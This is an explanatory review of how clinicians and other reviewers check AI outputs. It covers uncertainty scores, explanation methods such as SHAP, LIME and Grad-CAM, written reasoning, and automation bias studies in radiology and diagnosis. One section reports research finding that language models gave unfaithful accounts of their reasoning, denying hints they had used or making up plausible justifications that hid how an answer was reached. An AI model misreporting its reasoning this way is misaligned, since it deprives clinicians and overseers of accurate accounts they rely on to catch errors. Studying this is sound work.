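In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Showing them where the AI was uncertain raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the review time from 45 to 39 seconds. They may have checked the right places more efficiently, or they may have checked less.

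A displayed score can also affect users' confidence in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence moved towards the AI's score. Most started below it, so their confidence rose. This could be harmful if the AI is wrong, because a radiologist's own doubt often prompts a second look.

Users may learn to correct for misleading scores. *Learning to Trust* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI whose scores were reasonable, too high, too low or reversed, so that low scores meant it was more likely to be right. Jabbour and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people can adjust their trust through experience. In their own study, clinicians who had used decision support before missed 2 percentage points more treatments when the AI deferred than without AI. For clinicians who had not used it before, the difference was 13 points. The experienced group also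 included more physicians, which may explain part of the gap. Users can learn from experience only if they find out which outputs were right, and a radiologist may never find out whether a faint shadow was a bleed.

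## Explanations of single outputs

Some systems explain their outputs as well as scoring them. A bleeding detector may colour the part of the scan that influenced it most, and a language model may write a paragraph of reasons for its diagnosis. Developers hope that seeing bad reasons will lead users to reject bad outputs, but experiments with clinicians have found only mixed support for this. Explanations seem to help mainly when they direct users to evidence they can check quickly.

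The main kinds of explanation answer different questions:

| Explanation | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much did each input raise or lower this output? | Whether the inputs were correct, or what a missing one would have changed |
| LIME | Which parts of this case does the output depend on most? | How the model treats cases that are very different from this one |
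| Heat map | Which areas of the image pushed the model towards this answer? | What the model detected there |
| Similar past cases | Which known cases does the model treat as most like this one? | Whether they are alike in a way that matters medically |
| Written rationale | What argument supports the answer? | Whether the model used that argument |

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the result. The order can matter, so it averages over every possible order. The contribution of input *i* is:

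φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with *i*) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group of inputs S that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. |S| is the size of the group, and f(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a temperature fault has spoiled a batch of medicine, using only the size of the drift and how long it lasted. The average risk is 4 per cent. For today's fault, the model would give 10 per cent if it knew only the size, 6 per cent if it knew only the duration, and 30 per cent with both. (These numbers are invented.)

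| Order | Size adds | Duration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | 10 − 4 = 6 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Duration first | 30 − 6 = 24 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

The quality reviewer sees a starting point of 4, a bar of 15 for the size of the drift and a bar of 11 for its duration, which add up to 30. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only method of this additive kind that always matches the model's output and meets two other reasonable conditions. The proof concerns only the model's arithmetic, so the bars would still add up if a broken sensor recorded a drift of 12 degrees instead of 2. A careful reviewer might see the long bar for size and check the sensor, which would be useful. The bars would not show a power cut that the model had no data on.

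Software usually has to approximate SHAP values, because even 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Most models also cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other cases. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent of each other, so the software may average over combinations that almost no patient has, such as severe kidney failure with normal kidney blood tests.

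LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, only needs to be able to run the model. For an image, it works like this:

1. The software divides the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum of the patches to those scores.
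5. It highlights the patches with the largest weights.

In step 4, LIME looks for the weights that minimise the sum of π × (f − g)² over all the copies. For each copy, f is the model's score, g is the score from the weighted sum, and π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original image and σ controls how quickly distant copies lose influence. The result describes the model only near this case, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that even there a simple sum may describe a complicated model poorly. Patches also cannot explain some outputs, such as when a model labels sepia photographs "retro" because of the colour of the whole image.

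### Heat maps, similar cases and written rationales

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the widely used heat-map method of the same name. The last image-processing layer of a typical network contains a stack of small grids, each responding to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the score for "bleed" is to the values in each grid and averages this into one weight per grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets any negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the scan.

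The map is therefore coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues give a 14 by 14 grid for two common networks. On a CT slice 512 pixels wide, each cell would cover a square about 37 pixels across, which could easily contain both a small bleed and a harmless calcification. Setting negative totals to zero also removes the evidence against the answer, so the radiologist sees only the evidence for it.

Software can show a doctor similar past cases with their known diagnoses. It finds them by comparing the model's numerical representation of the new image with those of stored images. A doctor can look at the matches and disagree, which is harder to do with a table of how much each input contributed to the output. But two scans can match because they came from the same scanner.

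A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or justify its answer afterwards if the user asks. The two can look the same.

### Whether the explanation is true of the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, but a faithful explanation does not necessarily help a user spot a wrong output. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) point out that a full list of the weights in a large linear model may be faithful but is far too long for anyone to use. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a language model invents a justification that mentions a fracture in the third rib, the radiologist can look at the third rib. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, being able to check the answer with the explanation matters much more than whether the explanation is faithful.

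Researchers can test heat maps by damaging the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which should change a faithful map completely. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from another popular method, guided backpropagation, stayed much the same and mostly traced the edges of objects. Passing this test shows that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the model, which is a fairly weak requirement.

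Different methods can also explain the same prediction differently. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of Australian critical care, notes that technical researchers increasingly recognise this problem but had not studied it from the clinician's perspective. A doctor who sees only one explanation won't know that another method would have highlighted different inputs. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warns that heat maps, feature attributions and written rationales can make a system look more interpretable than it is.

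*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out four conditions for a model's written reasoning to be faithful. The steps must be relevant to how the model reached its answer, the answer must depend on them, and the account must be sound and complete, though it does not have to mention every calculation.

A common test of a model's stated reasoning is to add a hint to the question, such as a note suggesting that the answer is B. If the model switches to B but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), this happens frequently. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing hints they had demonstrably used. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which the written steps contain a mistake that the model corrects internally,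 so the answer is still right. A doctor's own theory can sway a model as a hint does, and the reasoning may then cite only the X-ray.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up plausible reasoning to support an answer given in the question. The fabrication was visible in the traced computations but not in the model's written output.

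Written reasoning is sometimes faithful, though. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that it tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it, but that models can also keep writing "reasoning" long after their answer is fixed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* finds that answers depend more on the written steps in computationally heavy problems and in models trained for reasoning. So the steps of a long dose calculation are probably a better guide to what the model did than a paragraph about a familiar rash. In one comparison in *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested only one kind of hint, reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. Many of these results come from models now well behind the best, and faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so a hospital can't assume that the results hold for the product it has bought.

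### What happened when people saw explanations

In an early test that made explanations look promising, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After they saw LIME's highlights, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

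In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a much larger test of whether clinicians could do the same. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed patients with acute respiratory failure (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Each clinician was to assess nine patients from written descriptions that included symptoms and examination findings, according to The Hospitalist. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

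The clinicians assessed two patients without AI. They assessed six more with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the older patients. For the remaining patient, the clinicians received advice from an imaginary colleague.

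Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The predictions changed this by the following amounts, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't. This could have been chance, since the data were compatible with anything from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2. Even with heat maps, clinicians using the biased models did far worse than they had with no AI.

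The heat maps did, in a sense, show what was wrong, but as Jabbour said, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A bright patch over bone on a chest X-ray is a less obvious sign of error than a wolf detector's reliance on snow. Ribeiro's students had also taken a machine learning course, and their task was to judge the model rather than treat a patient. The experiment with clinicians used written cases in an online survey, so they may behave differently on a ward, though a busy ward would not obviously make them better at reading heat maps.

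More recent evidence also shows little gain in accuracy from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also had a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. In a separate survey in the same review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, highly for trust and understandability, which suggests that clinicians can like heat maps that do not make them more accurate.

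*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for written explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and images. Some worked alone, while others saw advice from GPT-4, an older model, as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

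Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data only partly support this. GPT-4 diagnosed 80 per cent of cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it didn't, so some of the benefit may have come from more accurate advice. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

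The radiologists who saw the reasoning also don't seem to have caught more errors than those who saw only the diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who saw only a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the ranked list gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 80.0 per cent of the time. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format.

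Good explanations can make errors harder to catch. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Higher-quality rationales reduced by 21 per cent the odds of readers rejecting a correct suggestion, but raised by 71 per cent the odds of their accepting a wrong one.

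In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a palpable mass in her chest wall. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour. Its rationale described the scan persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

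Reviews of the wider literature also report mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians accept more wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. It also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that seemed highly reassuring.

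### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a theory that helps explain many of these results. They propose that users decide whether to accept the AI's answer, check it or do the task alone by weighing the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many users will accept the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

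In one study, 731 people looked for the correct exit in mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations were also more effective when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

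Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion from past studies. They list 29 comparisons and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the answer. They did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did so.

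The theory fits the heat map experiments well. A highlighted patch over the lung doesn't tell a clinician whether the patient has pneumonia, so the clinician still has to read the X-ray and weigh the other evidence. The theory also fits the earlier experiment with linked summaries, in which readers caught far more fabrications. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that users defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

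The theory fits the study by Song and colleagues less well. A better rationale should give an expert more claims to check, yet readers accepted more wrong suggestions when the rationale was better. Perhaps a persuasive rationale makes an error seem so unlikely that readers see no point in checking, even when checking is easy. This is still consistent with the theory, since users act on the effort and benefits they perceive, but effort alone does not explain it.

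When an AI picks the exit of a maze and shows a path to it, the path is unusually easy to check, because it either reaches the exit or hits a wall. But a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, since another path might reach it. Medical explanations have the same weakness. If a lung cancer detector highlights something outside the lung, its explanation is bad, but the patient may still have cancer, so the radiologist has to read the scan from scratch.

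The head CT software shades suspected bleeds, which helps in much the same way as drawing a path. The radiologist can look at the shaded spot and often decide quickly whether it is a bleed or a calcification. But when the software misses a bleed, it leaves the spot unshaded, and the radiologist has to read the whole scan to check the result.

### Explanation or validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explanations can help developers find faults, but argue that current methods cannot reassure a doctor that an individual decision is right. They want hospitals to rely instead on rigorous validation, which means measuring a system's performance on many patients, including patients from other places. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Doctors prescribe paracetamol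 without fully knowing how it works, because there is good evidence of what it does.

Experiments since 2021 mostly support the doubts about explanations of single decisions, but validation has gaps too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Such a model could do well in tests at one hospital and then fail at another where priests visit every patient or none. An explanation can expose this fault before the test results do. A developer or hospital committee can look for such faults before anyone uses the model, so the explanation need not appear at the bedside. Under the EU's draft Annex 22, medicines manufacturers should review influential features during testing.

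Some people want explanations for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why the software had flagged a patient as high risk so that they could decide what to do. The study argues that clinicians must be able to justify AI decisions to themselves and their patients. Fok and Weld add that explanations might teach people patterns that a more accurate model has found. They also note that European data protection law has a provision often called a "right to explanation".

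Validation cannot meet the needs of a patient who wants to challenge a decision or a trainee who wants to learn from the system. The patient, for example, gains little from learning that the system is right 95 per cent of the time. Both need an explanation that is faithful to how the model reached its output, even if faithfulness matters less for checking an answer. If a language model gives a plausible reason that it did not use, the patient may dispute the wrong point in an appeal, and the trainee may learn a rule that the model never followed.

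The clinicians in the HIV study mostly looked for explanations when the AI's prediction did not match their own judgement. This saves time, but it makes them least likely to read an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

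## Why users accept wrong outputs

Users sometimes accept a wrong output because they would have made the same mistake alone. At other times the output misleads them by changing where they look, how long they look and which answers they consider. In several experiments, clinicians were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. The size of this effect varies widely, and the studies conflict on how well experience protects against it.

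### Wrong flags and missing flags

Researchers call it an error of commission when a user follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when a user misses something the system did not flag. Errors of omission can be very common, even among experienced mammogram readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the mammograms and raised a false alarm in another 14. When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, or from roughly ten of the 14 cancers to five or six, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence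 reader performance on mammography*.

Users also follow false alarms. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that the AI was wrong in 12 per cent of cases, and that readers went along with 70 per cent of its misses and 76 per cent of its false alarms. The same AI still raised the readers' AUROC from 0.69 to 0.90, so a tool can make its users much better overall even when they miss most of its errors.

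### How a suggestion changes the reading

Anchoring means starting from the first answer seen and adjusting it too little. A radiologist who sees "highly suspicious" may consider whether the scan is only moderately suspicious but never seriously consider that it is harmless. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* describes a simulation in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the researchers made the AI's advice discordant, anchoring occurred in 33.9 per cent of cases and automation bias in 36.1 per cent. Heat maps roughly halved both rates, a better result than in the larger experiments, but six radiologists at one centre are too few to settle how well heat maps work.

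A suggestion can also lead users to spend less time looking for evidence against it. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that their gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests that they were responding to particular prompts, not just paying less attention throughout. Radiologists in the German screening programme likewise spent about half as long on scans the software had tagged as normal as on untagged ones.

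Users can also become more certain of an answer without looking at the case again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who read mammograms alone and then with AI. When the AI changed their confidence but not their answer, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time with correct AI advice and 40.0 per cent with wrong advice, but their confidence did not vary with whether the advice was right. Users' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the software has misled them.

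Trust of this kind is often reasonable. A quality reviewer who has checked fifty ratings and found them all correct has good evidence that the software is usually right, but little evidence about how it will rate an unusual fault. People also defer to human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

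### The 2023 mammography experiment

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

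| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

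The radiologists also disagreed with about one in five correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 25 of the last 40 mammograms correctly, while someone who copied every suggestion would get 28. A very experienced radiologist would get 28 or 29, so under these conditions human review made the results worse or left them about the same.

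Those conditions were far from ordinary practice. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The run of ten correct suggestions may have built trust, but the experiment had no comparison group without it, so its contribution is unknown. The percentages also compare readings with right and wrong suggestions, but not readings without any, so they don't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided.

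### Errors planted in language-model advice

A language model can mislead doctors even when they have been trained to use it and are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

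Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

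| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the harm was confined to the other three, physicians' reasoning scores on those cases would have been about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

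The trial doesn't show whether AI training works because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had been through it. The training might have prevented many errors or none. The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between getting bad advice and getting good advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial of whether warnings help. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

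The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new evidence. The light showed the average rating from three different language models, so a red light was a second opinion that the recommendation was wrong. Physicians may have done better because they thought harder, or because they trusted the light. If they trusted the light, they could still accept a wrong recommendation whenever all the models made the same mistake.

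### Errors the user would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same error alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often doctors would have done so. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from a pool of 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant generated diagnoses that the doctor couldn't see.

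Doctors' first diagnoses matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) when the suggestion was visible, and in 19 of 47 (40 per cent) when it was hidden. Much of the apparent deference may therefore occur because the same cases mislead both doctors and software. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −3 to 37, so the trial is compatible with showing the suggestion having no effect or a very large one.

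The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in an adjusted 75 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62 per cent without. This difference probably overstates the assistant's value in real practice, because the doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

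Other experiments do show that wrong advice can be worse than none. Readers in the study by Taib and colleagues found fewer cancers with the AI than they had alone, and clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did about 11 points worse with biased predictions than without AI. Liu and colleagues cite a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations also made accuracy lower than it was without AI.

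### How much experience protects

Experience usually helps, but studies disagree about how much. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring results in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging cases, written as text reports. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

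Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. The researchers prepared a correct and a wrong version of each estimate, and each resident saw only one. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then chose between biopsy, more imaging, short-term follow-up and ordinary annual screening.

| Correct choice of what to do next | Correct risk estimate | Wrong risk estimate |
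|---|---|---|
| Early residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early residents, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, cancers only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The wrong estimates barely affected the advanced residents. Their apparent improvement on cancers came from two extra correct answers out of 25. The early residents often sensed a problem but didn't fully act on it. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the correct ones. Across both groups, when residents were given a wrong estimate but put the case in the right BI-RADS group, they still followed the AI's advice on what to do next 19.4 per cent of the time.

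The study was small, and residents answered online without supervision, so they could have looked things up or taken as long as they liked. They also read descriptions instead of images, so a resident who read that a mass had irregular edges didn't have to find the mass first.

Two other studies found that experience protected clinicians from wrong AI outputs. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. On scans with false alarms, the share of ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers, but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong advice misled medical students most and did not, on net, mislead clinicians with at least 11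 years' experience. Those clinicians were also the least likely to keep their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so their resistance to wrong advice doesn't seem to have been mere stubbornness.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors, or with those of Taib and colleagues. The kind of error may explain the difference. An expert can look at a marked blood vessel and recognise that it is normal, but expertise may help less if the expert has searched less because nothing was marked. The advanced residents did resist false reassurance about cancers, but they had the findings in writing. No study has tested this explanation directly.

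Users' self-confidence, as well as their skill, may affect whether they accept wrong outputs. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites research in which more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But a confident user who is wrong may also reject correct advice.

### Difficulty and workload

The assistant tested by Cusacovich and colleagues seemed to help most in the hardest cases and do some harm in the easiest. In the hardest quarter of cases, doctors with the assistant were 44 percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis. In the easiest quarter, they were 8 points less likely. This makes sense because a doctor who already has the right answer can't improve it by following a suggestion, but might change it to a wrong one.

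However, the researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors without the assistant often got wrong, and then used the same doctors' results to measure the assistant's benefit. Suppose three doctors see a case of average difficulty without the assistant and all happen to miss it. The case then counts as hard, and the next doctors to see it will probably do better even if the assistant doesn't help them. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore treat the result as a hypothesis. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found no clear difference between types of case, but their study was too small to rule one out.

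The evidence on workload is weaker still. In the consultation trial, the assistant appeared to help less when a doctor had seen more patients in the previous two hours, but this could have been chance. The participants also worked from home, in quiet rooms, on simulated patients. A radiologist with forty scans waiting probably checks outputs less carefully than one with four, but these trials do not show how many more wrong outputs the busier radiologist would miss.

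### Why rare errors are hard to catch

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added extra cases to the normal workload of a practice with 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1 per cent of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in this setting than six of them did in a laboratory test where cancer was common. None of the radiologists reported noticing an added case.

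This is known as the low-prevalence effect, and *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that it has persisted despite a wide range of attempts to reduce it. Accurate flags from software help because they point the reader to the rare cancer. But the software's mistakes then become the rare event the reader has to find.

A quality reviewer in a medicines factory faces similar conditions, although applying results from mammography to fault records is an inference. Suppose a careful check of one fault rating takes ten minutes. On average, the reviewer would find an error every 100 minutes if one rating in ten is wrong, but only every 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, if one in 1,000 is wrong. At the lower error rate, a reviewer with other duties has good reason to check less carefully, and will also have seen too few errors to know what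 they look like.

A more reliable system can therefore lower the catch rate. This doesn't mean that it makes the work less safe, as these invented figures for 1,000 outputs show:

| | Older system | More reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 2 |
| Errors left | 40 | 8 |

The factory is better off with the newer system, but almost entirely because of the software. If its managers assumed that reviewers would still catch 60 per cent of errors, they would expect four to remain instead of eight. None of the clinical trials described above varied the AI's error rate while keeping the task the same, so the size of this effect in such work is uncertain.

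### From test sets to daily work

Catch rates from experiments are a poor guide to what will happen in a particular hospital. They differ widely, and the error rate alone doesn't explain why:

| Study | Share of outputs wrong | Wrong outputs that users did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 30% of the last 40 | 20 to 46%, depending on experience |
| *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* | 12% | 30% of misses, about 24% of false alarms |
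| Cusacovich and colleagues, consultations | 36% | 43% |
| Lester and colleagues, pill photographs | 21% | 81% without the uncertainty display |

The pharmacists in the last row probably did best because they could compare two photographs and see that the pills were different. A doctor given a wrong but plausible diagnosis has no such quick check. The rows also use slightly different measures. Dratsch and colleagues counted only correct answers, while the consultation figure counts any first diagnosis by the doctor that differed from the AI's.

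Experiments could make users look better or worse than they are at work. Test sets contain far more disease and far more AI errors than an ordinary shift. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that this may make readers more vigilant and more likely to correct errors. But participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, and they may never have used the tool.

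Clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya could press a button during their daily work to get comments from GPT-4o on a patient's record. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and judged that the model had made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them, or 7.8 per cent. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

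Clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62 per cent of all consultations, so in some of the 48 cases they may have ignored the advice without noticing that it was dangerous. The 48 cases therefore do not amount to a catch rate of 42 per cent. Ignoring the model also meant missing chances to reduce risk. The reviewers found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, but the model's advice reduced risk in only 118 consultations.

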